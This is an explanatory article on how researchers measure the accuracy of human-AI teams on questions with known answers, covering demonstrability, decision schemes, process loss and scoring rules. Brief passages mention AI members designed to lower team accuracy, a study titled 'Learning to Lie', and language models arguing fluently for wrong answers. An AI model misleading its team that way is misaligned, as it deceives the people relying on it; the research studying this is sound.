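# Measuring the accuracy of human-AI teams on questions with demonstrably correct answers

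## What is an intellective task, and why test human-AI teams with one?

A human-AI team is a group in which people and AI systems work toward a single answer. A doctor might work with a diagnostic program, for instance, or three quiz players with a chatbot. To learn how well such a team works and which members most influence its answer, researchers often give it questions whose answers they already know. Psychologists call these questions intellective tasks. Typical examples are trivia, logic puzzles and medical exam items. Much of the theory comes from research on all-human groups, especially by the social psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who distinguished intellective tasks from judgmental ones in 1980. His *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) reports that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. Experiments on human-AI teams test whether that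 still holds when one member is a machine.

An intellective task has "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". This is the usual definition, given by Laughlin and Ellis in 1986 and quoted by Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In practice the system can be logic, mathematics, a language or a body of fact. The important word is "demonstrably". A correct answer is more demonstrable the more readily a member who has it can show the others that it is correct, by rules they all accept.

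A judgmental task has no demonstrably correct answer, and a group succeeds at it by agreeing. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, give the jury verdict as an example. One verdict may well be right, since the defendant either did it or didn't, but often no juror can prove it to the others with the evidence they have.

Most tasks fall somewhere between these two ends. Levine and Smith put algebra and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle near the intellective end, and mock juries and questions of attitude near the judgmental end. Some tasks have elements of both. In one of Laughlin's experiments, a group tries to work out a secret rule (say, "diamonds") from playing cards that fit it. The group can demonstrate whether a guess contradicts the cards already on the table, but not which of the remaining guesses to try next.

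A task can have a recorded outcome without being intellective. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applicants with identical files. An AI forecasts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. A researcher can score the forecasts afterwards, but nobody could have shown from the files which forecast would turn out right. Intellective tasks can also require different skills. A crossword and an algebraic equation are both intellective, as *The Task Space*, a framework for classifying team tasks, points out, but the crossword draws on vocabulary and the equation on mathematical reasoning. Results from one kind of intellective task may therefore not carry over to another.

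### Four conditions for demonstrability

Laughlin and Ellis held that an answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold together:

1. The members share a conceptual system in which to solve the problem.
2. They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. Members who have the wrong answer know enough to recognise the correct one when somebody proposes it.
4. A member who has the correct answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to show it to the others.

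The list includes facts about both the question and the people answering it. A proof that convinces mathematicians may not convince people who never learned the notation. Levine and Smith add that relatively few group tasks fully meet all four conditions. Bonner and colleagues have turned the conditions into a 12-item questionnaire on which members rate their own team. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) gives an example of the statements they tried out: "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do." Such ratings measure how demonstrable a task seemed to the team, so a team that happily agreed on a wrong answer might also give high ratings.

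The answer to an algebra problem such as 3x + 7 = 22 is easy to demonstrate. Team members who have been to secondary school share the same system of algebra, and one equation with one unknown is enough information to find x (3x + y = 22 would not be). A member who couldn't find x can still confirm in ten seconds that 5 is correct by substituting it for x and seeing that 15 + 7 = 22.

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, takes more work. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collected 500 online group conversations about it. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

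The correct answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, and the A might have an odd number behind it, while the 7 might have a vowel. The K and the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind them, because K is a consonant and 4 is even. A common wrong answer is A and 4. In the study by Karadzhov and colleagues, about 11% of participants chose exactly A and 7 when working alone, and about a third did after discussion.

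The puzzle contains all the information anyone needs, but team members are less certain to share a system for solving it. A member who thinks even numbers must also have vowels behind them would have to turn all four cards, and will reject the argument for turning only A and 7 until the team agrees on how to read the rule. After that, the argument is short enough for most people to follow.

Trouche and colleagues tested how well people recognise a correct answer, using short, misleading sums. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, though ten is tempting. The researchers showed 42 students in Paris printed arguments from earlier participants, with no sign of how confident those participants had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the correct one switched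 to it in 45% of cases. No student with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. So people could tell a sound argument from an unsound one, though in most cases a single printed argument didn't change a wrong answer.

A group member who has the correct answer may still fail to demonstrate it. Someone who picked A and 7 by luck cannot defend the answer, and someone who understands the puzzle may get no chance to explain it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Motivation also matters. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that correct members were more likely to demonstrate a solution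 when they were in the minority. But Trouche and colleagues, describing the same work, report that a lone correct member with little confidence tended to keep quiet.

### Known to the researcher, hard to show to the team

When a quiz team is asked where Albert Einstein was born, one player might say Ulm and another Munich. The researcher can score the answer with certainty, because any encyclopedia confirms that it is Ulm. But the players have no encyclopedia, and they can't deduce the city from the question. The player who says Ulm can repeat it, or add that the family moved to Munich a year later, but the others can't check that any more easily. The player who says Munich may be just as sincere and sound just as sure.

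Levine and Smith class general knowledge and vocabulary among the tasks with "nonobvious" correct answers, which a group tends to adopt only if a second member backs them. When members can't prove an answer, the group relies on confidence instead. Trouche and colleagues cite research in which weighting each member's answer by that member's confidence reproduced what groups decided on general-knowledge questions. Trivia is therefore good for studying influence, because players can't check the answer and have to decide whom to believe.

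Whether a medical exam item works as an intellective task depends a lot on who is on the team. A typical item describes a patient's symptoms and test results and asks for the most likely diagnosis. Two physicians both know the vocabulary and the physiology, and the description contains the key findings, so one can show the other why a finding rules out a diagnosis. For a team of one physician and two laypeople, the same item is trivia, because the laypeople can only take the physician's word. *Group Problem Solving*, a course outline, also separates tasks with objectively correct answers from tasks with expert-defined ones. An item that asks for the "best next step" in treatment is plausibly expert-defined, since examiners chose the correct answer and medical opinion can change.

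A hidden profile distributes the evidence so that no member can find the answer alone. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Adams and Baker. Four facts favour Baker, and every member receives all four. Six facts favour Adams, but each member receives a different two. Each member therefore has four facts for Baker and two for Adams, and prefers Baker. If the members pool what they know, they have six facts for Adams and four for Baker.

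In this version of the task, the team as a whole has enough information to find the answer, but no single member does. Since nobody starts out with the correct answer, nobody can demonstrate it to the others, and the members have to assemble it from what each of them reveals. Levine and Smith review much evidence that groups discuss the facts everyone already has and neglect the rest. Even after pooling all their facts, the members might disagree about how much each one should count in a hiring decision, which makes this version more of a judgmental task.

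Members' beliefs about the task also affect the group's accuracy. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had students read a murder mystery and discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the guilty suspect, and others believed they did not. When the critical clues were scattered among the members, 67% of the groups that thought the case solvable named the right suspect, compared with 35% of those that thought the evidence insufficient. The groups that expected a solution also talked more about the critical clues. An experimenter who tells one team "find the answer" and another "give your best judgment" is therefore giving them different tasks, even if the materials are identical.

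### When the AI has the right answer

Fok and Weld apply Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, which were written for people, to AI advice. They argue that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Their clearest example is a maze, where the question is whether a path connects the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because a faulty path doesn't prove that no good path exists. For trivia, the AI can make an answer easier to check by quoting a trusted source. The answer "Ulm" is only an assertion until the AI adds the supporting sentence from the encyclopedia, which is close to proof if the quotation is genuine.

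Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies of AI advice. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score produced a gain without any explanation. This pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable themselves, when the results were already published. An experiment that deliberately varies checkability would be stronger evidence.

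Demonstration also works differently when a team member is an AI. A person who has guessed usually can't say much to defend the guess, and the others may notice. But a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, and Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply including an explanation raised people's trust in the AI. People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting an AI's correct answer because its explanation is bad. Motivation differs too. Laughlin and Ellis could treat it as a matter of effort, but an experimenter can design an AI member to lower the team's accuracy.

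An experiment's design may prevent the AI from demonstrating that an answer is correct. In 2023 Fok and Weld observed that most systems in this research offered one fixed explanation and could not respond to a person's objection. A team with such an AI is more like the groups that Claidière and colleagues allowed only to show their answers than like a group that can discuss them. A chatbot can respond to objections if the experimenter lets people talk to it.

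### The standard trial

Most experiments have four steps. The members answer privately, discuss, settle on a joint answer (the one that counts as the team's), and learn whether it was correct. The trivia experiment in *Learning to Lie* (2025) is a fairly complete example. In it, 25 teams, each made up of three university students and an AI agent, played 25 rounds. In each round, the students picked a difficulty level, and each answered alone and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. Finally, they reviewed which answers were correct and what they had earned.

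Team members have to answer privately before the discussion, because afterward nobody can tell what each of them knew before it. Feedback lets the members learn over the rounds how reliable the AI is, which is necessary for studying trust, but it also means that earlier rounds affect later ones. Researchers who want independent trials therefore withhold it.

Other experiments drop or reorder steps. Karadzhov and colleagues did not ask for a joint answer. Each participant submitted a revised choice of cards after a chat of roughly five to seven minutes, with a one-dollar bonus for the correct choice. In the quiz tournament of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the human players first agreed on a guess among themselves. They then saw the guesses of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could keep their own guess, adopt an AI's or give a new one. They made this final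 choice without being told whether their first guess was correct. This allows a comparison of the same people on the same question before and after they see the AI guesses. It doesn't quite isolate the AI's effect, because the players also get a second chance to think. Including some questions with a second round but no AI guesses would measure the effect of that second chance.

### What a known answer lets a researcher compute

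On a judgmental task, a researcher can record who changed their mind, toward whom, and whether the team ended in agreement. An intellective task has an answer key, so the researcher can also tell whether each change was for the better. The researcher needs the key to count how often members over-rely on the AI, by giving up a correct answer for its wrong one, or under-rely on it, by keeping a wrong answer when it offered the correct one. The key is also needed to work out how accurate the team's best member would have been alone, and therefore whether working together improved accuracy.

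Having an answer key makes the most visible difference when measuring agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups from *DeliData* using only AI agents. Each agent started from one participant's private answer, because a language model on its own solves the Wason task far more often than people do. The AI groups in the table below all ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat mode or reasoning mode. A smaller check with a second model, Qwen3-14B, also produced more agreement than the human groups had reached. Shao then repeated the replays with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" on the cards, so that the familiar letter-and-number solution would not help.

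| Groups | All agreed, correct | All agreed, wrong | All agreed, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, classic cards | 11.0% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| AI chat mode, classic cards | 54.0% | 32.0% | 86.0% |
| AI reasoning mode, classic cards | 84.0% | 12.0% | 96.0% |
| AI chat mode, neutral words | 36.7% | 43.3% | 80.0% |
| AI reasoning mode, neutral words | 24.7% | 74.0% | 98.7% |

The reasoning-mode groups showed almost the same level of agreement on both sets of cards, but checking their answers against the key shows that they went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Some of that drop may come from the wording, since the rule reads less naturally with the neutral words. The human total is also uncertain, because it counts silent participants by their last recorded choice. Shao gets 57% when counting only those who posted a message. This uncertainty affects how far the AI groups exceeded the human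 ones in agreement, but not the reasoning-mode groups' drop in accuracy.

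## How accurate should a team be, given what its members know?

Suppose a team of three people and an AI answers 80% of its questions correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the members would have been right alone and how much a discussion could have added. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used simple probability models to predict a group's accuracy from its members' accuracy, and the same calculations work when one member is an AI.

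Suppose a team of three people and an AI answers questions that each have two options. Each person is right 60% of the time, and the AI is right 75% of the time. The members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. The members' average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.638. The team would be expected to match this average if it adopted a randomly chosen member's answer to each question. The best member, the AI, has an accuracy of 0.75.

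### The chance that somebody knows

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone. One was the Tower of Hanoi, and the other two were about ferrying people across a river under restrictions. The groups succeeded in 8 of their 15 attempts, and the individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw attributed the groups' higher success rate to the interaction among their members.

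Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a duller explanation: a group of four has four chances of including somebody who can solve the puzzle. If each person solves it with probability p, then all n members of a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The group therefore contains at least one solver with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

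Three of Shaw's 21 individuals solved the puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives, so p was about 0.143. The formula predicts that 1 − 0.857⁴, or 0.46, of groups of four would solve it, and three of the five groups (0.60) did. For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula predicts 0.33, and two of the five groups (0.40) succeeded. With so few groups, differences of this size could easily be chance. None of the 21 individuals solved the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, so the formula predicts no successes, but three of the five groups solved it. Lorge and Solomon rejected the formula for that puzzle.

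They also proposed a model in which a puzzle has two stages. A group can then succeed without a member who could solve the whole puzzle, if one member can solve the first stage and another the second. Shaw's records make this plausible. In the jealous-husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did. If 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, the model predicts that 61% of groups will succeed, close to the observed 60%. But Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to match the result, so their calculation shows only that pooled ability could explain Shaw's finding.

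The simple formula is still useful as a baseline. Hoppe, who tested it in the thesis *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, points out that a group can outperform an individual without any help from interaction. A researcher can therefore credit the discussion only if the group is more accurate than the formula predicts, not just more accurate than a typical member.

When members differ in accuracy, the calculation multiplies their separate chances of being wrong. For the example team, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.016, so at least one member has the correct answer on 98.4% of questions.

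### What the team does with its members' answers

A team can give the wrong joint answer even when one of its members is right. A social decision scheme is a rule that maps the members' individual answers to the probability of each joint answer, and researchers compare schemes to see which best fits what groups do. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) describes five schemes that Laughlin proposed, including "truth wins", "truth-supported wins" and "majority". Under "truth wins", the team is correct if at least one member is. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must be correct. Under "majority", the team adopts the answer that most members chose. Massolo and Traversi define a majority as two-thirds of the members, which in a team of four means three people, the same as an ordinary majority.

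Applying a scheme requires first calculating how often each possible number of members is correct. In the example team, only the AI is correct on 4.8% of questions (0.4³ × 0.75) and only one person is correct on 7.2% (3 × 0.6 × 0.4² × 0.25), so exactly one member is correct on 12%. The table below gives the other probabilities, followed by the chance that the team is correct under each scheme. In the majority column, the team breaks ties at random.

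| Correct members | Share of questions | Majority | Truth-supported wins | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Team accuracy | | 0.702 | 0.864 | 0.984 |

Multiplying each share by the chance of success and adding up the column gives the team's accuracy. Under majority rule, that is 0.5 × 0.324 + 0.378 + 0.162 = 0.702.

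Majority voting needs no discussion and improves on the average member (0.638) because the majority outvotes scattered errors. It falls short of the AI's 0.75 because it gives stronger and weaker members equal votes. The three people voting among themselves would score 0.648, so adding the AI helps them, but copying its answers would help more. When the team splits two against two, the pair that includes the AI is right twice as often as the other pair, and breaking the tie with a coin toss ignores this difference. Letting the AI decide ties is a simple way of weighting votes and would raise the team's accuracy to 0.756.

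The 0.162 gap in accuracy between the "majority" and "truth-supported wins" rules is half the rate of two-against-two splits, which a vote can only settle by chance. A team that reaches an accuracy of 0.864 must be working out which pair is right, presumably because a correct pair can explain its answer better than a wrong pair.

Accuracy under truth wins is another 0.120 higher, the share of questions on which one member is right and the other three are wrong. To gain those points, the team has to side with a single dissenter against a three-to-one majority, but only when the dissenter is right. The team can gain the last 0.016 only if the discussion produces an answer that no member started with.

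The best-member baseline, 0.75, is the accuracy of the most accurate member, here the AI, over all the questions. The truth-wins figure, 0.984, is the accuracy the team would reach if it followed a member with the right answer whenever there was one, even if that member changed from question to question. A team can therefore have synergy, meaning that it beats 0.75, and still get many questions wrong that at least one member had answered correctly.

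### Process loss

According to *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner held in 1972 that anyone who knows a group's resources and the demands of its task can estimate the most it could achieve. This maximum is the group's potential productivity, and Steiner called the amount by which the group falls short of it process loss. He was pessimistic about groups ever eliminating this loss.

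If the example team answers 80% of its questions correctly, and truth wins defines its potential, then its process loss is 0.984 − 0.80 = 0.184. The same team beats its best member by 0.05. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

The course outline *Group Problem Solving* lists reasons for such losses. Groups tend to treat a problem that one capable person could solve as if everyone had to contribute, and members take roughly equal shares of the speaking time. High-status and confident members have more influence, but neither status nor confidence correlates well with competence. Members also conform to the majority when it is wrong. The outline includes a second version of the equation with a term for interaction gains, which allows for groups like those that solved Shaw's missionaries puzzle.

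The size of the loss also depends on how the researcher estimates the team's potential, and 0.984 is a generous estimate for questions with two options. Someone who is right 60% of the time might know the answer to 20% of the questions and guess on the rest. By the same reasoning, the AI would know 50%. At least one member would then know the answer to 74.4% of the questions (1 − 0.8³ × 0.5). If the team always accepts the answer of a member who knows it, and guesses when nobody does, its accuracy is 0.872. The 11-point difference between this figure and 0.984 comes from counting lucky guesses that nobody could have defended.

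Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose the three people are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 30% of the time on the hard half. Their average is still 60%, and putting 0.6 into the formula predicts that at least one of them will be right on 93.6% of the questions. Applying the formula to each half and averaging the results gives 82.8%, because all three often fail on the hard questions. Researchers therefore get a more accurate estimate by applying the formula to each question separately.

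### How well human groups do

Human groups are usually more accurate than their average member but less accurate than their best one. *Group deliberation*, a chapter on decision making in companies, cites Hill's 1982 review of fifty years of research, which found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member.

The chapter also describes an experiment by Thorndike (1938) in which people answered questions alone and then answered them again in groups. Groups were right 79% of the time when most members had been right alone, and 44% of the time when most had been wrong. Overall, the groups were right on 66% of the questions, while a majority vote of the private answers would have been right on 62%.

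That four-point gain is the net result of two larger changes. Most members were right on about 62% of the questions, but the groups answered 21% of those incorrectly, which lowered their accuracy by about 13 points. They also correctly answered 44% of the questions on which most members were wrong, which raised it by about 17 points. None of the three schemes in the table fits this pattern. Under a strict majority rule, the groups would have answered none of the second set correctly, and under truth wins they would have made no errors on the first.

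In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) used the card game in which players work out a secret rule. As *Group deliberation* describes it, the players start with one card that fits the rule, then choose a card in each of ten trials and learn whether it fits. The researchers compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately. The groups found as many correct rules as the second-best of the four individuals, and were as good as the best at avoiding guesses that the cards had already ruled out.

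A group that needs two correct members would produce exactly this second-best result if the better players found every rule that the weaker players found, because the best player would then be right whenever the second-best player was. But in another experiment, with different sets of evidence and more time, the groups matched the best individual on correct rules as well.

With more evidence, group members disagreed more. They voted less, took turns more, and came up with more rules as a group that no member had proposed alone. Very few of these new rules were correct.

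### When one correct member is enough

Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer correct members a group needs in order to adopt it. On mathematical problems, whose answers are highly demonstrable, their groups were best described by the "truth wins" model, in which one correct member is enough.

The task matters even when the people stay the same. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) gave 501 high-school students two tests, first alone and then either in groups or alone again. The tests were the Otis test of general mental ability and the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links three others. For example, "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Truth wins fitted the word associations best. On the Otis test, groups with three or four correct members behaved roughly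 as truth-supported wins predicts, but a single correct member faced strong pressure to conform. The same groups took both tests, so the difference can't be due to some students being more open-minded than others. A likely reason is that anyone who hears "cheese" can immediately check it against the three words.

Trouche and colleagues tested whether a correct member gets this power from arguments or from confidence. They gave 98 Swiss students this problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because the problem doesn't say whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. A married Linda would be looking at the unmarried Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have the married Paul looking at her.

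The students first answered alone, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons, and then discussed the problem in groups of three to five. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the reasons were sound. By that standard, 22% of the students were right alone, and 14 of 22 groups were right after discussion. All 11 groups that contained a correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of the 11, only one student had been right and the others had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong.

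Trouche and colleagues excluded one other group, which had a correct member but rejected the answer. Its members objected that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried. Excluding them is reasonable because they understood the logic and disputed only the premise, but including them would change the result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12.

The simple formula happens to predict the overall result well. With p at 0.22 and groups of about four, it predicts that 63% of groups will be right, and 64% were. But only half of the groups had a member who had been right alone, which is fewer than the formula predicts. Three other groups made up the difference by working out the correct answer together, although all their members had started with the usual wrong one. A match between predicted and observed accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a scheme. Researchers also need to check what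 groups do when they start with no correct members, with one, and with two.

Confidence seems to matter more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe one by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident person's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson likewise found that confidence affected what members supported during discussion, whether or not the members were right.

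Part of the disagreement may come from multiple-choice formats, in which some members who answer correctly have only guessed. They tend to be unsure and have no argument for their answer, so when the team rejects it, confidence appears to have decided the outcome. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by checking members' reasons. They also chose problems on which arguments were most likely to prevail, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

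An experiment by Trouche and colleagues with 151 French ten-year-olds found an exception in one arithmetic problem. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first gain. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted the correct answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. The children who were right could add up the transactions, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they could not explain what was wrong with the reasoning that led to €10. A member may need to refute the wrong answer as well as prove the right one to win over a confident opponent.

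In experiments by Massolo and Traversi, groups with only one correct member usually answered wrongly, even though the task was pure logic. Argentine psychology students judged whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises, first alone and then in groups of four or five. Average accuracy was 71% alone and 78% in groups. Massolo and Traversi conclude that the truth-wins model fitted best, but it accounted for only three more of the 192 group answers than the truth-supported-wins model did. When exactly one member had been right alone, the group was right 27% of the time. Three-quarters of those failures involved a single invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The students had only two options, so some of the lone correct members had probably guessed.

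A second study used arguments about abortion, and lone correct members prevailed in 7 of 17 cases. A majority rule described these groups better than a truth-wins rule did. Massolo and Traversi cautiously suggest that members were defending their position on abortion instead of judging the logic. So a group can treat a question as a matter of opinion even when its answer is demonstrable in principle.

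### When only the AI is right

A correct AI that disagrees with three people is in much the same position as a student who is the only one in a group with the right answer. If the AI can give a short proof, it may be able to persuade the team by itself, but on a trivia question with no source to quote, it probably needs another member to support its answer. People may also judge the same proof differently when it comes from a machine.

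The printed arguments used by Trouche and colleagues give a rough idea of how many people an AI could persuade with a single explanation and no discussion. In an online version with the problem about Paul and Linda, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer, and 39% of them switched to the correct one after reading an argument for it. In a follow-up with five arguments picked at random, 49% of 83 people switched. Almost all of those who switched could then justify the new answer. But the readers believed another participant, rather than an AI, had written the argument.

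If each of the three people in the example team accepted the AI's explanation at these rates, independently of the others, at least one would switch in 77% to 87% of cases. The AI would then have the one supporter that "truth-supported wins" requires, and that person could continue the argument in conversation. This only extrapolates from people reading human arguments about a single logic problem, but it suggests that an AI needn't persuade everyone at once.

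In the example team, the AI matters more when it supports a correct person than when it alone is correct. It is the only correct member on 4.8% of questions, but on 21.6% it agrees with the one person who is correct while the other two are wrong. Under truth-supported wins, the team gets all of that 21.6% right if people count the AI as a second supporter. If they count only another person's agreement, accuracy drops from 0.864 to 0.648, which is what the three people would have scored by voting without the AI.

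Those figures change if the people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every question has a tempting wrong answer, so that the three people are either all right or all wrong. Each is still right 60% of the time, but the AI is now the only correct member on 30% of questions (0.4 × 0.75). Truth wins would give the team an accuracy of 0.90. Both majority and truth-supported wins would give 0.60, because when the people are wrong, at most one member of the team, the AI, has the correct answer.

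To test whether an AI that alone is right persuades its team as often as a person in that position does, a researcher can take the questions that exactly one member answered correctly in private and compare how often teams adopted the AI's answer with how often they adopted a person's. The comparison is fair only if the questions are equally hard and the arguments equally good. One way to ensure this is to show different teams the same argument, attributing it to a person in some teams and to the AI in others. The questions also need careful selection because, if errors are independent, the example team would face a question that only the AI got right about once in a 25-round game.

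## What counts as a correct team answer?

Before testing any of these schemes, a researcher has to decide which teams were right, which requires a scoring rule as well as an answer key. Suppose that after three quiz players discuss where Einstein was born, two say Ulm, which is correct, and one still says Munich. The team counts as correct under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule. If a spokesperson answers for the team, the result depends on which city that player names. Averaging the members' scores gives the team two-thirds of a point.

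### Whose answer is the team's?

In the quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the players conferred and gave one guess. Many real teams decide this way, but a single guess doesn't show whether the players disagreed. If one player had the correct answer but the others didn't accept it, the researchers recorded the team's first guess as wrong. If the team then switched to the correct answer after seeing it from an AI, the AI may only have confirmed that player's answer.

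Karadzhov and colleagues instead collected a revised answer from every member and averaged the scores. With individual answers, researchers can also use a looser standard and count a group as successful if at least one member finishes with the correct cards. In 43.8% of the groups that met this standard, no member had solved the puzzle alone. This is good evidence that discussion can produce a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the group accepted it.

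*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest rule, counting a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right job candidate. The 138 groups of three strangers worked on a hidden profile about hiring a professor, and in some groups an AI that didn't know the answer moderated the chat. The share of correct groups was 32.6% without the AI and 56.5% with it.

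The groups with AI help also had at least four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members would have chosen the right candidate anyway and the AI's prompting helped persuade the third. Reporting the majority's choice as well would show how much of the gain came from such groups. The payment also encouraged agreement, because members earned a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate. Someone who expected to be outvoted therefore had nothing to gain by dissenting.

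The trivia experiment in *Learning to Lie* can avoid the problem by scoring a team on how much influence its members gave to whoever was right.

### Exact match or partial credit

An answer with several parts can be partly right. In the Wason task with the cards A, K, 4 and 7, exact scoring gives a point for turning A and 7 and nothing for any other choice. Karadzhov and colleagues also used a finer score, which gives a quarter of a point for each card that a member correctly turned or correctly left alone. Shao used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of cards in both the member's answer and the correct answer by the number in either.

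| Cards turned | Exact match | Credit per card | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A and 4 (common error) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) point out in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* that the per-card score is the same for the common error, for turning every card and for turning none. Yet turning all four cards would test the rule, while turning none would not. A member who makes the common error and then drops the 4 gains a quarter of a point without having noticed that the 7 matters.

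Shao rescored 100 of the human groups, counting a group as improved if its members' average score rose. 41% of the groups improved by exact match, and 77% improved by the Jaccard index. Much of the difference must come from members who moved closer to the correct pair of cards without reaching it. Partial credit also detects more declines, with 17.6% of groups getting worse by the corpus's own per-card scoring, compared with 4% by exact match.

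Partial credit also makes weak performance look better than it is. Someone who tossed a coin for each card would average 0.50 on the per-card score but would choose exactly A and 7 only one time in 16, or 6%. Participants averaged 0.59 before discussion, which is not far above guessing. After discussion, their average rose to 0.72, and exact accuracy rose from 11% to 33%. For a question with a demonstrably correct answer, exact match is the natural main score, since a team that turns A alone hasn't solved the puzzle. Partial credit is useful for finding out whether a discussion moved people any closer to the correct answer. A researcher who chooses the score after seeing the results can report a success rate of either 41% or 77%.

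Trivia players phrase answers in their own words, so somebody has to decide whether "Einstein's theory" is close enough to "general relativity". In the quiz tournament, two independent judges checked the answers and agreed on more than 95% of them, and a third expert settled the rest. An automatic grader scored the AI systems' answers. If the grader is stricter or more lenient than the judges, the AI systems will look slightly less or more accurate than they are.

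### Silent members and unfinished groups

About a fifth of the participants in Shao's 100 groups never posted a message. The corpus records each person's latest card selection, so a member who picked A and 4 and then left still has an answer. If the other members all settle on A and 7, that old selection prevents the group from counting as unanimous. Shao therefore calculated full agreement in four ways.

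| Whose answers count | Groups | All agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All members, by their last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| All members, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |
| Members who submitted a final answer | 98 | 52.0% |
| Members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |

The second row amounts to 23 groups. If Shao used the same recorded selections for the first two rows, only one of the 55 groups with a silent member counted as agreeing. The groups where everyone posted were also smaller, averaging 3.2 members compared with 4.4 in the others, and fewer people can agree more easily. But if silent members are left out, a group can count as agreeing even though one of them disagreed.

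The choice of definition also affects conclusions about accuracy. By the first definition, only 11% of all groups agreed on the correct answer. In 33% of groups, at least one member had started with the correct answer, so under "truth wins" at least 33% should have ended up right. The gap may overstate the evidence against truth wins, because in some of the groups not counted as correct, members with the correct answer may have persuaded everyone who was still taking part.

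Measured accuracy also depends on how unfinished groups are counted. Córdova and colleagues excluded 42 groups in which somebody didn't cast a final vote, four in which a member sent no messages and two with fewer than ten messages in total. Of the 138 groups they kept, 67 were correct, or 48.6%. Counting all 48 excluded groups as failures would lower the figure to 36.0%. The lower figure is more relevant for estimating how often such a group will deliver a correct decision, and the higher one for studying how discussion works.

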